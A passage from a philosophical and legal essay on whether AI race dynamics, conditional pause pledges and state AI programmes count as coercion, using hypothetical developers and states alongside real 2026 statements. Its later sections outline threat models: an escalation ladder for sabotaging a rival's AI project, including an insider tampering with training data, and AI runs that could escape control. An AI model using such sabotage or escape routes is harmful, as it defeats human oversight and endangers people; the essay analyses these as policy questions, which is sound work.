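Endangering people and taking a company's market are separate matters, and the wrongfulness test and the choice test both have to apply to the same threat. If Rigel's model were perfectly safe and very popular, it would put Castor under great commercial pressure without wronging it. A dangerous model might wrong everyone at Castor, but the company would have no commercial reason to hurry if that model sold badly. Even when a model is both dangerous and popular, Castor can't use the danger to pass the wrongfulness test and the lost sales to pass the choice test. Suppose a baker keeps explosives in his cellar and also sells better bread than the baker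 next door. She can demand that he remove the explosives, but she had to cut her prices because of his bread.

If Rigel made its model completely safe, Castor's reaction would show whether it objects mainly to the danger or to losing customers. Anyone who feared for their life would be relieved, but Castor would not get any customers back.

The complaints are more alike if Castor races to protect people from Rigel's model. Amodei thinks well-built AI systems will be among the best defences against carelessly built ones, so a developer could sincerely hurry for this reason. That developer would be like a town that builds a flood wall because the dam upstream is badly maintained. The town can blame the dam's owner for the danger and perhaps for the cost of the wall, but the owner has not threatened to flood the town unless it builds one.

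### Dangers that come without a condition

In plain scaling, Rigel will train its model whatever Castor does, so the danger is not conditional on Castor's choice. If the model has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, Castor's staff face that risk whether Castor races or spends four months on its tests.

The moral baseline doesn't help Castor here. Its staff may be worse off than they have a right to be, but this is true whether or not they race. A robber's victim hands over her wallet because she expects that to make her safer, but racing puts Castor's staff in more danger, because it adds the risk from Castor's model to the risk from Rigel's.

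A threat can be coercive even if the harm is uncertain. A robber who threatens to play Russian roulette on his victim is coercing her, even though she would probably survive. A catastrophic risk can also be part of a threat if its size depends on what the recipient does. Suppose Rigel could reduce the risk from its model from 1 percent to 0.2 percent by adding safeguards, and tells Castor that it will add them only if Castor sells Rigel the chip contract. Castor's answer affects 0.8 percentage points of risk, or 64 million expected deaths. If releasing the model without the safeguards would violate people's rights, Rigel is threatening to do wrong, and Castor could fairly say that Rigel coerced it into selling the contract, though not into scaling.

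### When both companies add the same risk

Castor is also scaling, so anything it proves about the danger of Rigel's model may apply to its own. Suppose each company trains one model with an independent 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If only one company goes ahead, the total risk is 1 percent. If both do, the chance that neither model causes a catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 percent, so the total risk is 1.99 percent. Each company therefore adds 0.99 percentage points to the risk its rival already creates, or about 79 million expected deaths.

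Suppose also that each company employs 5,000 people. Rigel's model adds about 50 expected deaths among Castor's staff, and Castor's model adds about 50 among Rigel's. Castor needs a moral principle to condemn Rigel, and each of the usual ones condemns Castor too:

- If 79 million expected deaths are too many for Rigel's product, they are too many for Castor's.
- If Castor's staff have a right against a 1 percent risk of death, so do Rigel's.
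- If the fisherman could reasonably reject a principle that lets Rigel train its model, he could reject the same principle when Castor relies on it.
- If Rigel needed the public's consent, so did Castor.

The two companies' complaints against each other may cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one person may expose another to the dangers of driving partly because the other may do the same in return, within a fair system that benefits them both. Castor claims the freedom to scale, so it is in a poor position to deny Rigel that freedom and has less right to complain about Rigel's risk than almost anyone else. The fisherman doesn't train models and gets no such freedom in exchange, so he can still complain about both companies.

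Castor's own wrongdoing would not prove Rigel innocent. One burglar can hold another at gunpoint, and the second can truthfully say that the first coerced him. But Castor wants people to blame it less for its own scaling. If it argues that scaling at this level of risk is wrong, it needs a better excuse for having scaled. If it argues that such scaling is acceptable, it loses its reason for saying that Rigel did wrong.

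The companies also cannot both clear themselves by showing that each model's risk is acceptably low. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the benefits of AI, and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, 35 releases would be more likely than not to cause extinction.

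*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from similar reasoning that people should refuse all further risks of extinction, unless AI lowers the overall risk or the alternative is worse. One reader replied that a successful project might make the world permanently safe, so that nobody would have to take the risk again. That would be a reason to run one exceptional project very carefully, but it would not justify two companies in releasing a slightly better model every few months.

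### Claiming to be safer, or only to have followed

Castor may reply that its model is less dangerous than Rigel's. Suppose its risk is 0.5 percent and Rigel's is 1 percent. Castor would then add less risk than Rigel, but it would still increase the total risk unless it also changed what Rigel does.

| What happens | Castor's risk | Rigel's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castor stays out | None | 1% | 1% |
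| Castor scales and Rigel carries on as before | 0.5% | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Castor scales and Rigel copies its safeguards | 0.5% | 0.4% | About 0.9% |
| Castor scales and Rigel hurries to stay ahead | 0.5% | 1.5% | About 2% |

With these figures, Castor makes the world safer only if its example cuts Rigel's risk by about half. Amodei believes Anthropic has had this kind of good influence, and says other companies have become more interested in its responsible practices after losing recruits to it. But he also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and the recruits' choices don't show which effect is larger.

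Castor is in a worse position to make this argument because it dropped four months of safety tests. It can hardly defend its scaling by saying that it is careful and then ask to be excused for being less careful. If its scaling did make everyone safer, it did the right thing and has no blame to pass on to Rigel.

Castor may also say that Rigel started the race and that Castor only followed. This may explain why Castor raced, but as Häggström points out, an explanation isn't automatically an excuse. Most of the industry could make the same claim. In Häggström's account, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI.

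American negligence law does not accept common practice as a complete defence either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of it. By the same reasoning, if Castor's tests were worth their cost, it should have run them even if no other developer did.

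The reply is better if both models would fail for the same reason. Suppose Rigel uses a new training method that has a 1 percent chance of being catastrophically unsafe, and Castor later copies it exactly. Castor's model would kill everyone only if Rigel's would do so anyway, so the total risk stays at 1 percent and Castor adds nothing. Rigel may have added the full 1 percent if Castor would never have used the method first. Castor could then condemn Rigel's risk without condemning its own, but it would have to show that its model added no other dangers and that its pursuit did not make Rigel hurry. Even then, it would have to answer for any smaller accidents that its tests would have prevented.

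## Judging pledges to pause if others pause

Rigel has also pledged to stop scaling once the other leading developers verifiably do the same, and Castor calls this an ultimatum. Real developers made similar statements in 2026, though most promised much less than Rigel.

### What developers said in 2026

Scientific American reported that Anthropic, one of the fastest-moving AI companies, said in June that the industry should be ready to slow down. The statement was *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. They wanted the world to have the option of pausing, and proposed work on systems that would let developers check that others had stopped. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or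 near the frontier verifiably did the same.

This statement is the closest any of the leading companies came to a pause pledge, but it is weaker than Rigel's. "We expect that we would" is partly a forecast, and expecting to do something is not the same as promising to do it. The statement also has an extra condition, since it depends on verification systems that don't exist yet.

The July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to support the development of tools for slowing down AI, but commits nobody to using them. It later had 1,386 signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stressed this distinction and thought it was why so many people could sign. He quotes OpenAI's endorsement, which forecast that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Some signatories added their own forecasts. Leo Gao of OpenAI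 wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally, and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever wrote that the plan would work only if it was international.

In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Amodei then published the first of his two essays. Only one of its three steps, admitting outside evaluators, was a pledge, and it did not depend on anyone else. Amodei also wrote that pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies halt training.

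Other companies responded quickly. Altman said within a day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Musk posted only "Dario is right" (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing", and Altman said that by pacing he did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Of these responses, only Altman's included a specific commitment, to admit evaluators.

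By November, Amodei was calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That pledge does not depend on what rivals do.

### Two conditionals and a baseline

Rigel's pledge is a pair of conditional statements:

- If Castor and the other leading developers stop at the present limit and admit inspectors, Rigel will stop too.
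- If any of them refuses, Rigel will keep scaling.

Anthropic's June statement contains only the first of these. Most readers will infer the second, just as a child promised a biscuit for tidying her room assumes she won't get one if she doesn't. Anthropic encourages this inference by arguing that a pause by one lab would change which lab leads but accomplish much less than a joint pause. But its policy allows for pauses in other circumstances, so unlike Rigel, it has not promised to keep going.

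If Castor refuses to pause, Rigel carries on scaling, as it was doing before it made the pledge. Castor ends up no worse off than it expected to be, so the pledge is an offer when the baseline is what Castor expected. Under Wertheimer's wrongfulness test, the baseline is instead what Castor has a right to, so the result depends on whether Rigel has a duty to stop.

Castor's answer may also make no difference, because Rigel will keep scaling if any other developer refuses to pause.

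### If Rigel must stop anyway

If Rigel's next model is so dangerous that training it would wrong the people it endangers, Rigel must stop, whatever its competitors do. Many experts seem to accept a duty like this. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for joint pauses, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey's statement did not make pausing conditional on what competitors do, but it referred to "AGI labs" in the plural, so some respondents may have imagined all the labs pausing at once.

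Developers also accept the principle. Amodei promised to stop if safe AI proves impossible, and he made no exception for the case where a rival continues. Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Both would deny that their present plans are reckless.

If Rigel does have this duty, it resembles the pharmacist who charged $50 for medicine he already owed his customer, because it is asking for something in return for a pause it already owes people. If Castor refused, its staff would be left exposed to a danger they have a right to be spared, so the pledge is a threat.

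But the pharmacist's customer did not owe him $50, whereas Castor probably owes the world a pause. Castor builds models similar to Rigel's, and most arguments for stopping Rigel apply to Castor too. Suppose two farmers both let poison run into a river, and one says he will stop when the other does. The villagers downstream can fairly complain that he should stop now, but the other farmer can hardly complain about being asked to stop poisoning people.

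The same point limits what Castor could gain by pleading duress. If it signed an agreement to pause and later persuaded a court to cancel the agreement, it would be free of the contract but would still have a moral duty not to train the model.

### If Rigel is free to carry on

Now suppose the danger is small enough, or the benefits large enough, for Rigel to scale without wronging anyone. Castor has no right to be free of Rigel's competition, so it loses nothing it was entitled to if it refuses the pledge. Rigel is offering to give up something it is permitted to do, like a shopkeeper who proposes that both shops in a village close on Sundays.

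A pledge to pause if others pause may be a poor offer. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slower progress. A freeze favors whichever company has the best model when it begins. If that is Rigel, Castor would give up its chance of catching up, while Rigel would give up only the chance to extend its lead. Castor could reasonably ask for better terms, such as a limit that lets it draw level first, but turning down the offer would leave it no worse off than before.

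Competition law may still forbid the arrangement, as the Valassis case and the subscribers' suit over an alleged AI slowdown suggest. In both disputes, the complaint is that companies were too willing to cooperate with their competitors.

White's objection to blackmail is weaker against Rigel. Both Rigel and a blackmailer let a serious decision depend on what somebody else does, but what other developers do affects how much good a pause would do, while a blackmailer's fee has little to do with the decision. Rigel would be more like the blackmailer if it asked for Castor's chip contract in exchange for pausing.

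### If the duty depends on what others do

Rigel might also have no duty to stop alone but acquire one when the others stop. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people should give up their unlimited freedom for the sake of peace when others are willing to do so too, but that anyone who does it alone makes himself easy prey. Fishing limits can work similarly. A fisherman who stays at home while the rest of the village empties the lake saves few fish, but once the village has agreed on a limit, he cheats his neighbours if he exceeds it.

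On this view, Rigel's pledge describes when its duty to pause begins. While the others race, Rigel violates nobody's rights by racing too, so refusing doesn't leave Castor below the moral baseline, and the pledge isn't a threat. The pledge also differs from an ordinary offer, because once the other developers have stopped, Rigel owes them a pause and may not charge extra for it. By contrast, a shopkeeper who is free to open on Sundays can offer to close if his neighbour does, then withdraw the offer before the neighbour accepts, or ask for money as well. Castor would have the same duty as Rigel, so the others could complain about it if it were the last developer still racing.

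This fits Anthropic's reasoning best. Hobbes worried about what happens to the person who goes first, but Anthropic argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply lets the least cautious developers catch up. The strength of this argument depends on how the others react. Suppose each developer's next model has an independent 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and one developer pauses alone. The last column below shows how dangerous each remaining model would have to become for the lone pause to increase the total risk.

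| Developers | Total risk if all scale | Total risk if one pauses and the rest carry on as before | Risk per remaining model above which the pause backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.00% | 1.99% |
| 5 | 4.90% | 3.94% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 9.56% | 8.65% | 1.11% |

With only two developers, the remaining model would have to become about twice as dangerous, which is a lot to expect from one company's pause. With ten, each remaining model would only have to become about a ninth more dangerous. Anthropic's argument is therefore more plausible in a crowded industry, but it still needs evidence that competitors become less careful when one of them stops. They might instead become more careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence induces others to race. If so, a pause by Anthropic could reduce the pressure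 on them.

A developer that says its duty to pause depends on others should also help to get them to agree. If a fisherman says he would respect a catch limit if others did, but never comes to the meetings where the village might agree on one, his neighbours have reason to doubt him. Anthropic promised to research verification and to talk with policymakers and other AI companies. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wanted labs to start designing the necessary mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

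### Why the pledge cannot force anyone to race

Castor's complaint fails even on the assumption most favorable to it, that Rigel must stop anyway. Rigel has asked Castor to pause, and the penalty for refusing is that Rigel keeps scaling. Castor refuses by racing, so it can't say that Rigel forced it to race. Similarly, if the corrupt pharmacist's customer walks out without paying, she may complain that he withheld her medicine, but she can't say that he forced her to keep her $50.

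If Castor had paused, it could at least argue that Rigel coerced it into pausing. Because it raced instead, it can only complain that Rigel should have stopped without being asked, which is a complaint about danger that everyone Rigel endangers can make.

Castor may reply that it raced because of Rigel's scaling, whatever Rigel said about pausing. But that is a complaint about plain scaling, in which Rigel demands nothing. The pledge slightly improves Castor's position, because Castor can now do something that might make Rigel stop, and before it could not. Castor may well doubt that the other developers would agree, but then it should blame them for the plan's failure, and they haven't threatened it either.

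A false pledge could do harm. Suppose Rigel pledges to pause if Castor does, then keeps training in secret after Castor pauses. Castor would have a strong complaint, but it would be about fraud rather than coercion, because Rigel would have tricked it into pausing.

### Whether the pledges are only reasons to continue

A more cynical view is that companies make these pledges to make racing look respectable. A company that will stop only when everyone else verifiably stops may never have to stop. Anthropic itself thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. It also says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly carried on could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called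 the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". In the autumn Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals for pacing that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. If Meta counts as a frontier developer, Zuckerberg's opposition alone could prevent the condition from being met.

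Sincere pledges can also change nothing. Suppose five developers each promise to pause if, and only if, the other four do. They keep their promises whether they all pause or all race. If they all race, each can tell the public that it is willing to stop and that the others are the obstacle.

Two details of Anthropic's statements support the cynics. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible, which suggests that he doesn't expect Anthropic to have to carry one out. And in the June statement, Anthropic insists that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it specifies none of these for its own pause.

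The best reply is that verification would make the pledges credible. Two developers may both want to stop and still race, because each fears that the other will cheat. If inspectors could catch cheating quickly, stopping would be less risky, and a developer that still refused would have a weaker excuse. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as evidence that countries can build such a system, but admits that the infrastructure and trust took decades to develop. Amodei considers the outside evaluators key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Constantin, the evaluators at Anthropic get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

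Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI followed within a day. That is some evidence that one company's commitment can prompt another's, though admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice than pausing. Anthropic later sent a signal that required more sacrifice when it delayed its own training, again without waiting for its rivals.

Evaluators can't see a training run in a country that keeps them out. They also can't test a company's pledge to pause if others pause until the others do. Until then, they can look for preparations, such as written conditions for pausing, a plan for how the company would use its chips and researchers during a pause, and contracts that allow for missed release dates. A developer that had made these preparations would give its rivals good reason to believe its pledge. If it had made none, its rivals could fairly suspect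 that it was using them as an excuse not to pause, but they could not say that it had forced them to race.

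## Judging a state's AI programme

Rigel took Castor's customers, whereas Cardia's government fears for its country's security. The government blames Rovia's national laboratory for its own decision to suspend outside testing. On a moralized account of coercion, whether this counts as coercion depends on what states owe each other. International law doesn't settle that moral question, but states have argued in court about how heavily a rival may arm itself and which threats it may make.

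### What a state may build

In the 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. One of its justifications was that Nicaragua had armed itself so heavily that it must have aggressive plans. In Nicaragua v United States, the International Court of Justice (1986) thought it "irrelevant and inappropriate" to examine this allegation. It held that no rule limits any sovereign state's armaments except rules which that state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise.

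The US Congress had also complained that Nicaragua was becoming a communist dictatorship. The Court replied that a state does not break international law by adopting a doctrine, and that other states have no right to intervene just because they dislike its political system. So Cardia would have no legal grounds to object to Rovia's laboratory merely because Rovia is powerful or authoritarian. If a state may buy as many tanks as it likes, it may presumably build data centres, which have many peaceful uses.

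Treaties can make some uses of AI unlawful. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of biological weapons, so if Rovia had joined, it would break the convention by using its models to design a pathogen for its army. No comparable treaty limits how capable a state's models may be.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, offer Cardia a better legal argument. They argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. The precautionary principle holds that states should not postpone preventing serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain, though they admit that lawyers still dispute its exact content. Even if they are right, Rovia could meet this duty by supervising its laboratory strictly, because a duty to regulate dangerous AI does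 not ban national programmes. Cardia might break the law before Rovia does, because it has just suspended its own testing rule.

### When possession is a threat

The UN General Assembly later asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The UN Charter forbids the "threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. Some states argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons violates this rule, because a nuclear deterrent works only if other states believe its owner might use it.

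In its advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) accepted that possessing nuclear weapons may show that a state is prepared to use them. But it held that the legality of the threat depends on the intended use. Possession is an unlawful threat if the state would use the weapons against another state's territory or independence, or if even using them in self-defence would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate.

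The Court based this on a general rule that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be. A state may announce that it will fight off invaders, because self-defence is lawful, but it may not threaten force to gain territory or to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths".

The Court's rule has the same structure as moralized accounts of coercion, and it is almost a legal version of the inheritance view. Under both, the threatened act has to be judged before the threat, and the listener's fear is not decisive. But the rule covers only force, so it leaves open whether a state may threaten to stop selling chips. A state also breaks the rule as soon as it makes the threat, whereas most philosophers think a threat coerces only if it succeeds. Cardia could therefore prove that Rovia had made an unlawful threat without proving that Rovia had coerced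 it.

### A national programme that demands nothing

Rovia's laboratory may be a danger to Cardia, but Rovia has not made even an unlawful threat, because it has not declared that it will do anything to Cardia. The Court's reasoning about possession doesn't help much, because a nuclear missile has very few uses, while the same data centre can be used to search for new medicines and to plan drone attacks. To show that the programme was a threat of force, Cardia would need evidence that Rovia intended to use its models in an unlawful attack, such as war plans or a speech claiming one of Cardia's provinces. Cardia would then have good reason to fear Rovia, but to show coercion it would still have to say what Rovia wanted it to do, and Rovia is unlikely to have wanted it to suspend safety tests.

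In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei gave a different explanation for such races. He said that a legislature can bring competing Western companies under one law, so that each knows the others must take the same precautions. The United States and China have no common legislature. They are in "Hobbesian international anarchy", he said, and will race by default. This fairly describes Cardia's problem, and it might help to justify Cardia's decision, since nobody will make Rovia hold back. But the lack of a world government doesn't coerce Cardia, because it is a circumstance, like a drought.

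Official policy in the United States and China is closer to plain scaling than to a demand that the other side race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Diplomats use that phrase for sanctions, and the obvious target is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. According to Anthropic, many in Congress and the Trump administration have championed those restrictions.

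On Wertheimer's account, the restrictions can be coercive only if the United States has attached a condition to them. If it would refuse to sell the chips whatever China did, it is weakening a competitor and has made no proposal. If it offered to lift the restrictions in return for a change in Chinese policy, that would be a proposal, and China would have to show that it had a right to the chips. The Nicaragua judgment mostly counts against such a right. The Court held that a state may stop trading with another when it wishes, unless a treaty or other legal obligation requires it to continue. The United States had such a treaty with Nicaragua, and the Court found that the general embargo of 1985 violated it, but that an earlier 90 percent cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota did not defeat the treaty's purpose. China's strongest legal argument would therefore come from trade agreements that both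 countries have signed, but those usually contain exceptions for national security.

### A coalition that brings its adversaries to terms

Amodei proposed a more ambitious policy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei called these the stick and the carrot.

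As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated. Amodei expected that they would eventually be better off if they agreed to "give up competing with democracies", to get the benefits and "not fight a superior foe". The physicist Max Tegmark quotes this prediction in *The Hopium Wars*, where he criticises the plan.

Amodei called this strategy his current guess, and as a company's chief executive he can't propose it on behalf of governments. But suppose Rovia leads such a coalition and proposes the bargain to Cardia, which is now a dictatorship. Like Rigel's letter about the joint training run, the bargain combines an offer with what may be a threat.

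The carrot is an offer if Rovia owes Cardia none of the benefits. Rovia surely has no duty to hand over its best models. Medicines are a harder case, because if the coalition discovered a cure for malaria that cost a few cents a dose, it might owe the cure to anyone dying of the disease. Withholding it until Cardia's government changed its policy would then resemble the corrupt pharmacist's demand for $50. The right to the cure would belong to the patients rather than the government, but threatening them could still coerce the government, as the robber coerced the bank clerk by threatening the customer.

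The meaning of the stick depends on who would attack first. Rovia might mean only that Cardia would face a stronger army if it ever attacked. Rovia may lawfully defend itself, so it may also lawfully say that it will. But if Rovia means that it will attack unless Cardia stops competing, it is threatening force to make another state follow a political and economic path, which is the Court's example of an unlawful threat. Amodei's wording fits either meaning. In negotiations, a government would have to be much clearer, because Cardia's generals would probably take the wording as a threat to attack.

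A defender of the second version might reply that a dictator has no right to rule, and so would lose nothing he was entitled to. Under the Nicaragua judgment, that is not a lawful reason to use force. The reply has some moral merit when applied to the dictator himself, but most of the people killed in the war would be conscripts and civilians, who have a right to live whoever governs them.

On either reading, the coalition wants Cardia to stop competing, so Cardia can't say that the bargain forced it to race, though it can complain about the danger. Tegmark points out that "scaling quickly" is a euphemism for racing to build artificial general intelligence, so the coalition would be doing what it wanted its adversaries to give up.

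Amodei thinks a lead would make the race safer. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that making its systems safe, whereas two evenly matched countries would have no time to spare. In 2026 Anthropic similarly hoped that democracies could secure a commanding lead by 2028 and so avoid a neck-and-neck race. The argument is plausible if the country that is behind accepts its position, but it may not.

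### Why a bid for superintelligence invites attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at almost every cognitive task) are also reasons for rivals to attack. People who want the United States to race generally assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and consider what a nuclear-armed rival would do.

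Such a rival relies on being able to retaliate if attacked. A superintelligence that could find its submarines or shoot down its missiles would leave it defenceless, so it has to act before the project is finished. It might launch a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories and hope that the war stayed small. That would be a terrible gamble, but the rival might prefer it to permanent subjection. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's coalition proposal as a clear reason for China and Russia to worry.

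Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, the project might stay secret, or the rival might think it could still win the race. The first contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed, and the second is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. The third requires a close race, in which the leader can't be confident of winning. They conclude that well-informed states would rather hold back together than race, and would race only if they expected others to do so. They therefore recommend an agreement that each side can verify.

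The argument depends on the assumption that AI would give one state a decisive advantage. If AI improves armies gradually, rivals can keep up and have much less reason to risk a war. History also suggests that governments often have reasons to risk a war but don't act on them. The United States did not launch the preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed. In the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not attack.

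A state can also have a reason to attack without having a right to. Cardia may be terrified of Rovia's laboratory and may calculate, correctly, that bombing it is the safest course, but this doesn't show that Rovia has wronged Cardia. If it did, a state could take away its neighbour's right to build something by being frightened enough of it, and in a race where each state feared the other, both would lose that right.

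### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that pursues one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. They think AI superpowers are already in a similar standoff, because large data centres are easy to sabotage and very hard to protect.

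A state could escalate its sabotage gradually, starting by spying on the project. It might then get an insider to tamper with the training data so that the model performed badly for no apparent reason. After that, it could openly attack the cooling or power systems with malware, and then use missiles. The last stage is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to publicize its readiness to take these steps, and to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, such as data centres that only run consumer services.

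Suppose Rovia tells Cardia, "Stop your new training run, or we will disable the data centre." This is a conditional threat. Cardia stops, and complains that Rovia coerced it. A moralized account gives different verdicts in the following cases, even though the threat and the pressure could be exactly the same in each.

In the first case, Cardia is training a model to forecast floods and design drugs. It has tested the model carefully, and the training run endangers nobody. Cardia has a right to finish the run, and disabling the data centre would violate that right. Rovia's threat to do so therefore meets the test for wrongfulness, and Rovia has coerced Cardia if Cardia had no reasonable alternative.

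In the second case, Cardia is about to let thousands of AI systems design their own successors without supervision, and there is a serious chance that nobody will be able to control the result. Cardia has no right to impose that risk on Rovia's people. If Rovia can stop the run only by cutting the data centre's power, and can do so without hurting anyone, it would be defending its people. The outage would leave Cardia no worse off than it has a right to be, so Rovia's threat, like a police officer's order to an armed man to drop his gun, is not coercive.

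The right to defend has limits, however. If Rovia could stop the dangerous run with malicious software but instead threatens to bomb the building with 500 technicians inside, it is threatening to violate the technicians' rights, so the threat is coercive even though Cardia ought to stop the run. Cardia may condemn the threat but is still not permitted to restart the run.

| Cardia's project | Rovia's threat if Cardia continues | Wrongfulness test | UN Charter |
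|---|---|---|---|
| A safe model for medicine | To bomb the data centre | Passes | Unlawful |
| A safe model for medicine | To stop buying Cardia's exports | Fails, unless Rovia owes Cardia the trade | Lawful, unless a treaty forbids it |
| A run that may escape control | To cut the power, harming nobody | Fails | Disputed |
| A run that may escape control | To bomb the building when software would do | Passes | Unlawful |

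The UN Charter is stricter than morality in the third row. It permits force only in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or when the Security Council has authorised it. Training a model, however recklessly, is not an armed attack, so a court could find Rovia's threat unlawful even though Rovia had a good moral defence. However, some states claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, and lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force.

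Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why a state might sabotage a rival's project. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate other states. If the risk is high enough, the first is a good reason to call the project wrongful. The second is weaker, because a state that becomes very powerful has not yet done anything to its neighbours, any more than Nicaragua had by enlarging its army. The second reason would be much stronger if the state had announced that it meant to make the others obey.

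An act can be destabilizing without being wrongful. If Cardia buried its data centre under a mountain, that would be destabilizing, because Rovia could no longer threaten to disable the centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to do this, and compare such an agreement to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences. Without an agreement, Cardia wrongs nobody by burying the centre. If Cardia signs one, Rovia gains a right that Cardia keep its word, though a breach wouldn't automatically give Rovia a right to bomb the centre.

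Rovia may also be mistaken. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". That is a prediction about deterrence, which depends on what rivals believe, but the threatened state's rights depend on more than that. If Rovia sincerely but wrongly thinks that the flood-forecasting model will escape, we may blame Rovia less, but Cardia still had a right to train the model.

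Rovia can reduce this problem by demanding an inspection instead of a halt. A family that stores fuel in its cellar may have a duty to let the neighbours inspect the tanks, even if the tanks are safe, because the neighbours can't otherwise know. Cardia could object that inspectors would steal its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a data centre and report only whether it complied with the agreed limits. If that worked, Cardia would have a much weaker reason to refuse. Rovia would have to accept inspections too, because Cardia's people have the same interest in not dying in an accident.

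### The test of nuclear deterrence

All these verdicts depend on the principle that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do. Nuclear deterrence is the best-known reason to doubt this. Suppose an enemy has destroyed a state's cities. Retaliating against the enemy's cities would kill millions of civilians and save nobody, so most people would think it wrong. Yet the threat of retaliation may have prevented wars for decades, and many of the same people think the threat was permissible. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that in such cases it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do.

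The International Court of Justice noted that no state, including those that defended deterrence, had suggested that it could be lawful to threaten an unlawful use of force. The nuclear powers argued instead that using nuclear weapons would sometimes be lawful. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the matter. The Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) records that it found the threat or use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful, but could not decide whether either would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence".

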